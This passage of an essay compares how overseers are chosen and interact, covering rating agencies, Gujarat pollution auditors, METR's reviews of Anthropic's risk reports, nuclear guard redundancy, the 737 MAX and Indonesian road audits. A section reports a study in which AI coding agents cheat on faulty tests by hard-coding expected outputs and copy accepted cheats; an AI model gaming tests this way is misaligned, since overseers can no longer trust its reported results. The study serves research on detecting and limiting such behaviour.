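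More agencies give the issuer more ratings to choose from, so competition makes the bias worse in this model. If investors commissioned the ratings, they would have no reason to hide the low ones. But Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings might then collapse, because an investor can often benefit from information somebody else bought.

The weakest assumption is that investors accept published ratings at face value. An investor who sees one rating might assume that any unpublished ratings were worse, which would push issuers to publish them all. That pressure is weaker when investors can't tell whether an issuer hid a second rating or never paid for one. Some banks and funds also needed highly rated assets to satisfy regulations, so they had a reason to buy them even if they doubted the ratings.

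### What happened to ratings as Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated the rating industry until Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew into a substantial third competitor, partly through mergers around 2000. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to study how competition affected Moody's and S&P's ratings of companies and their bonds.

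Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative. Their correlation with bond yields (the returns that investors demand) fell, and they became worse at predicting defaults. A uniform rise cannot explain either result, because it would have left the order of borrowers unchanged and investors could have adjusted to it. The defaults are the better evidence, since a weaker correlation with yields might only mean that investors had stopped relying on ratings.

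Moody's and S&P rated nearly all large American corporate bonds, so an issuer could rarely keep an unwelcome rating from the public, and hidden ratings are unlikely to be the main cause. The agencies more likely changed their own standards or took less care. Becker and Milbourn offer several explanations from existing theories, and one familiar theory concerns reputation. Suppose inflating a rating would bring an agency an extra $1 million in fees, but with a 15 percent chance of destroying a reputation worth $10 million in future business. The expected loss is $1.5 million, which is more than the extra fees, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new competitor reduces the value of that future business to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $0.9 million and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

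Few of a credit rating agency's customers will object if its ratings are too high. "Ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", according to a passage quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded.

Other economists dispute the claim that Fitch's entry inflated corporate bond ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were rising for some other reason. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

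For government bonds, the effect of competition seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient in order to win business. Agencies tended to inflate ratings less when regulators put more pressure on them, so a third party can partly offset the issuers' influence.

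### The auditors of Gujarat

Rating agencies were never assigned to issuers at random, so the effect of letting issuers choose is hard to isolate. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, came closer to isolating this kind of effect. The state requires its most polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid its auditor.

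Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this system with a reformed one over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the reform. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians also repeated some of the auditors' measurements at randomly chosen plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

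At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit. Honest but imprecise measurement would have put some readings just above the limit, so most of the error was deliberate or came from auditors who had not measured at all.

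Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted most. Duflo and colleagues therefore have evidence of an effect on pollution as well as on the reports, which is rare in studies of oversight. After years of false readings, the regulator could now identify the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties.

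The experiment cannot show how much of this came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, because the reform combined random assignment with central payment, a fixed fee, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy. Random assignment and central payment gave auditors less reason to please a plant but no reason to do the work. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could save money by staying at home and inventing plausible figures, though the repeat measurements made that risky. A government that copied only the random assignment might get far less improvement than Gujarat did. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of pay for accuracy either, because by the second year auditors had also had more time to learn that technicians were checking them.

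The central pool also has to be trustworthy. If the plants could influence whoever assigned the auditors, they would again be choosing their own auditors, but less visibly.

### Who chooses an AI developer's evaluators

AI developers also use outside evaluators, and they usually choose them and decide what they may examine. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considered among other dangers whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the possible harm. The report includes Claude's own review of this assessment.

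In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

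Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. Those examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and could learn this only because METR had seen the omitted examples and was able to say so.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and left its conclusions unchanged. Even an unused veto can distort what the public sees. If a company can suppress reviews, readers see only the ones it allowed and cannot know how many it blocked. Reviewers who hope to be invited back may also soften a draft before anyone needs to veto it. The October review was so critical that heavy softening seems unlikely.

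METR (2026) published another harsh review in May, this time of Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. It objected that the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

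The terms of access then improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and could publish their conclusions without a veto. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

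That power mattered in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like readers who are told how many graders a developer asked, METR's readers couldn't see what was missing, but they knew not to treat the published evidence as complete.

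Access also revealed a difference between the August report's two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

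Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It says they need expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company, and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Even a government evaluator therefore depended on the company's permission, though the refusal does not show that Anthropic feared a bad result.

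Payment is less direct than in Gujarat or the bond market. METR seeks donations and takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens (units of model use). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens are the companies' main product and can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a grant programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

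These ties make METR less independent than a financial auditor is supposed to be, but they do not show that its judgements are wrong, and its published criticisms are evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic does. Gyges's other objections are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner.

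| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in Skreta and Veldkamp's model | Issuer | Issuer | Enough for an unbiased forecast | Issuer |
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Emissions at the plant | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random draw | Central pool | The same, with some readings repeated | Auditor reports to the regulator |
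| METR's October review | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Mainly donors, with tokens from AI companies | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Mainly donors, with tokens from AI companies | Internal report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |

Companies find it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator when several of them use the same one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. None of the four could pick a more lenient evaluator for that exercise, although each could have declined to take part.

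### When competition among overseers helps

A monopoly can be a bad overseer too. It may keep using an outdated test because nobody offers a better one, and if it wrongly refuses a good product, the maker has nowhere else to apply. Competition can help with both problems, but the result depends on who chooses between the competitors and what that party wants.

Suppose five laboratories have each developed a different safety test for pesticides. The tests miss 30 percent of harmful products on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between tests. If farmers and neighbours can identify the most accurate test and insist on it, the share of harmful products missed falls to about 24 percent. If manufacturers choose the most lenient of the same five tests, the share rises to about 36 percent.

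The first outcome requires people who care about accuracy and can measure it. Bond defaults expose a poor rating agency within a few years, but a drug's harm may take ten years to appear, and an AI catastrophe may have no precedent. In such cases customers can't easily tell an accurate overseer from a lenient one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests let one evaluator check another's results without waiting for a disaster.

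One advantage of having several evaluators is that they bring new methods. METR has tested companies' internal models, looked for weaknesses in their monitoring systems and surveyed 349 technical workers about how they use AI. Its tests also supplied evidence missing from Anthropic's February report. A company or government evaluator working alone might have done some of this, but would have had less reason to look for what its own methods missed.

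Adding a second evaluator with the power to approve lets applicants escape a bad monopoly. The resulting system, a polyarchy, wrongly refuses fewer good products but gives harmful ones a second chance at approval. An American bank gets a similar second chance by switching between state and national charters. The option to go elsewhere is therefore most useful where wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals, as they might for a cheap medical test with no side effects.

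A random draw can preserve some of these benefits without letting the overseen party choose. A developer whose product was refused could ask for a second opinion from an evaluator picked by lot, with both verdicts published. Gujarat's reform likewise kept its private auditors but took the choice away from the plants, and it paid the auditors for accuracy, which gave them a reason to improve their methods. But a lottery needs a large pool of qualified overseers. Where only one or two organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, drawing lots between them would hardly reduce the influence of a developer that could still refuse them access.

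## How overseers weaken one another

A second opinion is less useful if the evaluator who gives it relies on the first. Evaluators who know that others are checking the same thing may also check less carefully, and the people they oversee may take more risks. Most of the calculations so far assumed instead that evaluators work the same way however many colleagues they have.

### More guards, less security

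After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why this could make the plants less secure.

An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. A guard who secretly works for terrorists can let them in no matter how many loyal guards are on duty, and each new recruit might be that guard. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The risk of losing the aircraft is then 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. All four engines would almost never stop on the same flight, but twice as many engines could explode. Boeing used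 a similar argument to claim that its 777 was safer with two engines.

The approval body has a similar problem if its tests are confidential. Suppose each evaluator has a 2 percent chance of leaking them. With five evaluators, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6 percent. A developer who has the tests can game all five evaluators at once.

Sagan's next reason is shirking, which means doing less because you expect others to make up for it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Genesis apparently crashed because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. His suspicion is reasonable, but the mistake may also just have been very hard to see.

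Sagan calls the remaining danger overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks and may neglect other precautions. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had lost height and left the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Because the industry trusted the spare engines, it had not trained the pilots to handle losing all of them.

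Developers might respond to a stronger approval body in the same way. Suppose 5 percent of the products they submit are harmful and a single evaluator misses a tenth of those, so 0.5 percent of submissions are harmful products that get approved. Three such evaluators, judging independently and deciding by majority, would reduce this to 0.14 percent. But if developers then cut back their own testing and the harmful share rose to 20 percent, the figure would be 0.56 percent, slightly worse than with one evaluator.

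Norman argues that when a safety rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will find a way round it, for example by propping open a locked door. An evaluation that needs five signatures instead of one gives people more reason to bypass the process.

### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004) accepted in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that guards affect one another, but objected that nobody knew how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by a fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. Additional guards might even make one another more effective at first. In one of his curves, a lone guard at a large site is only 10 percent effective, and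 each additional guard makes everyone 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches about ten.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Guards gain from company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | Over 99% | 99% |

The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force. Sagan's assumption makes two guards the best number, while the others favour five or more. Bunn rejects Sagan's curve because many facilities have large guard forces, so experienced people evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses after a handful of guards. This is fairly weak evidence, because terrorists hardly ever attack these facilities and a bad choice could go unnoticed for decades.

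Bunn also gives reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stand and fight. A larger force can also have people work in pairs wherever one traitor could cause a disaster. One traitor is a serious problem for a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not for a force of twenty. An evaluator might similarly find it easier to reject a powerful company's product if colleagues are likely to agree. More evaluators would not help against a leaked test, though, since a single leak is enough to compromise it.

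How an organisation expands also matters. Bunn cites interviews and other evidence that some plants met the new security requirements with longer shifts, hastier background checks and less training. These measures would weaken a guard force even if its guards didn't rely on one another.

Bunn proposed using data from mock attacks, in which guards and attackers fight with equipment like that used in laser tag. Such tests could show how forces of different sizes perform, but they would probably understate shirking because the guards know when they are being tested.

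### A simulation of the guards

Because so little data is available, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests the logic of Sagan's argument by simulation. In the conference version, the simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed. Managers hire more whenever they think security is too low, but they take months to notice a change and months to hire. Without side effects, security rises to the desired level.

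In the first simulation of side effects, the managers can supervise at most ten guards. Once they hire more, infiltrators find it much easier to get in. Security improves for a while, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring still more guards, which makes infiltration more likely and security worse.

Shirking on its own has a milder effect. The simulation assumes that once a site has more guards than it needs, their effectiveness falls, to a minimum of 55 percent. Under its equations, managers who hire more than ten guards may end up with about 17 doing the work of ten. Security still reaches the target but costs much more. When infiltration is also possible, shirking makes it worse because managers have to hire more people to get the same protection.

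Overcompensation alone doesn't reduce security. But as managers feel safer, they open more risky facilities, which need more guards. Eventually infiltration can undo the system, and a weaker enemy only delays this.

Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulations support two of Sagan's three hypotheses, that hidden common causes make security worse and that shirking makes it inefficient. The simulations confirm that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that real guards behave this way. The result on shirking depends on the 55 percent minimum, because enough extra guards will always make up for lost effort if there is any fixed minimum above zero. Sagan's own numbers had no such minimum. The most practical result is that security reached its target when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired. For the approval body, this would mean spending part of the money for new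 evaluators on vetting and supervising them.

### When two checkers catch less than one

Shirking doesn't require anyone to be lazy. Suppose it costs a checker c to examine a file properly, and that a checker who does so finds a flaw with probability d. A missed flaw costs each checker L, a figure that already allows for the chance that the file has no flaw. Looking saves a lone checker dL on average, so it is worth doing if

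dL > c.

If a colleague also looks, the first checker's work matters only when the colleague misses the flaw. The saving is then

d(1 − d)L.

Suppose checkers find 90 percent of flaws and L, the expected loss if nobody looks, is $100. Looking saves a lone checker $90, but only $9 if a colleague always looks too. A checker whose time costs $50 would look when working alone but not when working with that colleague.

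The two checkers could agree that one of them will do all the work. They would then catch 90 percent of flaws, the same as a lone checker. If they can't coordinate, each may look only some of the time. They settle where looking costs exactly as much as it saves, so if m is the chance that the colleague misses a flaw, dLm = c. Each checker therefore misses a flaw with probability m = c/(dL), and both miss it with probability m². A lone checker misses it with probability 1 − d, so the pair catches less than one checker when

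c/(dL) > √(1 − d).

In the example, this happens when looking costs more than about $28. (Above $90, even a lone checker wouldn't look.)

| Cost of looking | How often each of two checkers looks | Flaws the pair misses | Flaws a lone checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | 1% | 10% |
| $20 | 86% | 5% | 10% |
| $50 | 49% | 31% | 10% |
| $80 | 12% | 79% | 10% |

In the last two rows, larger groups of checkers miss a larger share of flaws. At a cost of $50, three checkers miss 41 percent, and a very large group misses almost 56 percent.

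The size of the penalty matters less than who bears it and for what. If the two checkers split the $100 loss equally, looking saves each of them at most $45 but costs $50, so neither looks. Suppose instead that their employer charges each checker the full $100 for any flaw that checker misses, even if the other catches it. Looking then saves each of them $90 again, so both look, and together they miss only 1 percent of flaws. Each checker's catches also help the employer see what the other missed.

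Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models checkers who choose how carefully to look, not only whether to look. Each checker becomes less careful as the team grows, and whether the team as a whole misses more or less depends on how much effort a checker needs to halve their misses. If each further halving takes more effort than the last, a larger team misses less. If every halving takes the same effort, ten checkers miss exactly as much as one, and if each takes less effort than the last, a larger team misses more. Extra checkers are therefore most useful on work where extra care soon stops reducing each checker's misses.

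### Experiments with pairs of inspectors

In experiments, people check less when they share the task, but only under some conditions. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) asked people to check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Paired participants who expected feedback only on their team's performance checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person.

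A loss of that size cancels the benefit of a second monitor when individuals are already reliable. If a lone monitor would find 90 percent of failures, each partner finds 67.5 percent, and two such partners working independently together find 89 percent. If a lone monitor would find 70 percent, the pair still finds 77 percent. In the experiment, partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair then did better than one person. The effort model predicts this result when each checker is held responsible for their own misses.

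Visual inspection gave a more favourable result. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, the paired inspectors searched for longer than people working alone, and they found more targets but raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, the second searched for less time. The pair still found more targets than one person, and the second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first.

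Cymek also describes a document-checking experiment in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Shirking therefore tends to appear when it is sensible, which is when a colleague seems competent, the colleague's verdict is visible, and nobody assesses the two separately. An approval body that shows its second evaluator the first one's verdict saves time and perhaps avoids some false rejections, but it also gives the second evaluator a reason to check less carefully.

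### When duplication still helps

In Ting's model of duplicate government agencies, several agencies may achieve less than one because each can leave the work to another. Duplication can still help a politician whose aims differ from the agencies'. It helps less if even one agency has nearly the same aims as the politician, and it can be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

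These conditions make sense for overseers too. If one evaluator already cares about safety as much as the public does, a second adds little protection against bad aims and may tempt the first to relax. If every available evaluator is somewhat lenient, having several is more useful as a hedge against bad aims. A government needs this hedge less if it can easily replace a bad evaluator, but replacement is often hard where expertise is scarce, as it is in evaluating advanced AI models.

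The bodies that supervise an agency can also shirk. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative committees that can each pay for an audit whose results both receive. Suppose an audit costs $30,000 and is worth $20,000 to each committee. Together they would gain $10,000 from it, but neither will pay for it alone. The committees in this model agree about what the agency should do, so merging them would be enough to get the audit done.

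Better audits and better sharing of results can make a committee more likely to leave auditing to others, because it gains more from their audits. But some benefits, such as publicity for exposing waste, go only to the committee that investigates, which gives it a reason to act. Similarly, public credit for finding a fault could keep several evaluators working when a shared penalty would not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

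Aviation regulators openly rely on one another's work. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing aircraft, other countries' authorities usually accept much of its work instead of repeating it. The FAA in turn delegates much of the checking to Boeing employees who act on its behalf.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017, and other authorities approved it largely because the FAA had. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push its nose down after a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 189 people on the first flight and 157 on the second.

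In March 2019, countries acted separately to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded it on 11 March, and the European Union and the United Kingdom did so on 12 March. That day the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

Mutual recognition had spared dozens of countries from repeating a long technical examination, which many of them lack the engineers to do. Separate examinations can also lead to different aircraft. Downer describes how European regulators read a rule on separating the 747-400's backup wiring more strictly than American regulators did, although the wording was identical. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process, and the aircraft now exists in two versions. The redesign was expensive, but the disagreement exposed an ambiguity in the rule that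 a single regulator might never have noticed.

Mutual recognition hid how few people had examined the 737 MAX in depth. Most of its many national certificates rested on one examination, which itself relied heavily on the manufacturer. If the FAA missed 10 percent of serious defects, a second authority of equal ability that independently repeated the whole examination would reduce the share missed to 1 percent. Re-examining a randomly chosen tenth of the work would reduce it only to 9.1 percent. An authority that accepts another's approval can save most of the effort of an examination, but it loses most of the protection that a second examination would provide.

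Each country had kept its own power to ground aircraft, so none had to wait for the FAA to admit a mistake, and passengers in China and Europe were protected before those in the United States. But the authorities did not decide independently. Each could see what the others had done, and each new grounding made it harder for the rest to keep the aircraft flying. Many acted before anyone had established why the second aircraft crashed. They turned out to be right, but the same pressure could spread a mistaken grounding just as quickly.

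### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents that share their work can influence one another in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents were programming, not overseeing anyone. Each task came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned whatever the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

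When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether it had passed the tests. Once the record contained a cheat that had passed, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Some team members cheated without first seeing a cheat accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team members did.

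Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Agents seem to have learned from an accepted cheat both how to do it and that the system allowed it. A rejection corrects only the second, because the method is still visible in the record.

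Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, but the team experiments, which changed only what agents saw, make it likely.

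Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without the messages. In the team experiments, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted the cheat.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not others. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

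Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model does better may depend on the task.

AI overseers would behave in the same way only if they could see one another's verdicts or methods before judging. They would also need a forbidden shortcut, such as approving a file without reading it, and some sign that the system accepts work done that way. A developer might give that sign by accident, for example by rewarding judges for agreeing with the rest of the panel. Finally, working honestly would have to put them at a disadvantage. Vaid's agents could not pass the test honestly, whereas a judge who reads a file carefully can often reach a verdict that everyone accepts. The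 nearest equivalent would be a panel on which careful refusals keep being overruled.

Hiding the judges' verdicts from one another would block this route, just as it prevented shirking among Cymek's inspectors. But it would also block the kind of warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's networks. A panel could instead let judges report a faulty test immediately but keep their verdicts hidden until all have decided.

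## Finding and repairing a faulty overseer

Hiding verdicts until every judge has decided keeps a mistake from spreading through a panel, but it doesn't find the judge who made it. A faulty overseer goes on passing harmful cases until somebody notices the fault and somebody puts it right, so

total harm = harmful cases passed per day × (days to detect + days to repair).

### One fault in three structures

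Suppose the approval body receives 100 phone apps a day and a single evaluator judges them all. A flaw in the evaluator's standard lets through 10 harmful apps a day. The body has no other evaluator to compare this one with, so it takes 60 days to notice the flaw. Retraining one person takes another 5 days.

Now suppose five evaluators divide the apps at random and only one has the flaw. That evaluator passes 2 harmful apps a day and approves more apps than the others do, so the body notices in 10 days. Repair takes 20 days, because five people have to agree on whose standard is wrong and what should replace it. If all five learned the flawed standard on the same course, however, nobody stands out. The body is then as slow to notice the flaw as it would be with a single evaluator, and repair is still slow because the group has to agree.

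| Structure | Harmful apps passed per day | Days to detect | Days to repair | Total harmful apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 10 | 60 | 5 | 650 |
| Five evaluators, one flawed | 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Five evaluators, same flaw | 10 | 60 | 20 | 800 |

Ten days is a realistic detection time for this workload. If evaluators normally approve half their apps, after ten days the flawed evaluator will have approved about 20 more than its colleagues' average, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8. A body with a tenth of the work would need 100 days to see the same gap.

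Five evaluators also have more chances to go wrong. If each develops flaws as often as the single evaluator does, and they share none of them, the body will have five isolated flaws for every one it would have had with a single evaluator. Those five flaws together account for 300 harmful apps, compared with 650 for the single evaluator's one flaw. The five evaluators do less harm overall unless they share more than 70 percent of their flaws.

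The two structures need different improvements. Halving the time taken to detect the single evaluator's flaw would prevent 300 harmful approvals, while halving the repair time would prevent only 25. When one evaluator in five is flawed, two thirds of the harm occurs during repair. The body can avoid most of that harm by suspending the flawed evaluator on day 10 and giving its work to the other four, which limits the total to 20 harmful apps. A body with one evaluator can suspend it only by halting all approvals. Aviation regulators took a similar step with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the United States grounded for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA worked on the repair. Neither retraining nor suspending an evaluator removes the harmful apps already on sale, so the body also needs the power to recall apps and a record of who approved each one.

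Repair can be slow even when the fix is technically easy. The statistical tools that American courts use to predict reoffending are simple to retrain or replace, but no single authority has jurisdiction over all the places that use them. Rost concludes that this fragmentation limits correction more than the technology does.

### Who corrects the corrector?

Whoever finds and repairs a faulty overseer is also an overseer and may be faulty, as may any supervisor added above them. A few levels of supervision can still help, but they often rely on the same information, as NASA's did before the Challenger disaster, and nobody supervises the top level.

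Appeals rely on the people hurt by a verdict to detect errors, and those people have their own reasons to do it well. But developers appeal only against refusals. Suppose an evaluator wrongly refuses ten products a month and wrongly approves ten, and appeals reverse eight of the wrongful refusals. That leaves two wrongful refusals and ten wrongful approvals, and an evaluator who dislikes being overruled learns that approvals don't get overruled. Letting injured users challenge approvals would help to balance this, but they can do so only after the injury.

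Rotation limits how long one evaluator's personal flaw can last. If evaluators serve for 30 days and a flaw begins at a random point in the term, it lasts about 15 days on average, which would reduce the single evaluator's 650 harmful apps to about 150. Rotation also makes standards comparable. American state and federal examiners revealed the gap between their ratings by taking turns at the same banks. But each outgoing evaluator takes experience with them, and may pass the flaw on if they train their successor.

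Random rechecks don't depend on anyone complaining or leaving. If the body rechecks one approval in 100, on average 100 harmful apps get through before a recheck finds one, however fast they arrive. When the five evaluators share a flaw, rechecks would find it in about 10 days instead of 60, and 300 harmful apps would get through in total instead of 800. Rechecks would take 50 days to find the isolated flaw, so comparing the evaluators works better in that case. These estimates hold only if the people doing the rechecks don't have the same flaw.

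The regress of overseers checking overseers comes closest to ending at an external anchor, a fact such as whether a borrower defaults or a bridge falls. These facts often become known late or cover only part of the goal, and imperfect anchors need checks of their own, which is why Afrin and Shihab use two. Someone also has to read the anchor honestly and act on it, but reading a measurement leaves much less room for error or favouritism than judging a whole file, so the next overseer has less to check.

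### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

An anchor of this kind allowed a direct comparison of central and local oversight. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its annual budget, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the labour. The team could steal by inflating receipts or by billing for labour that villagers had given free.

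Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

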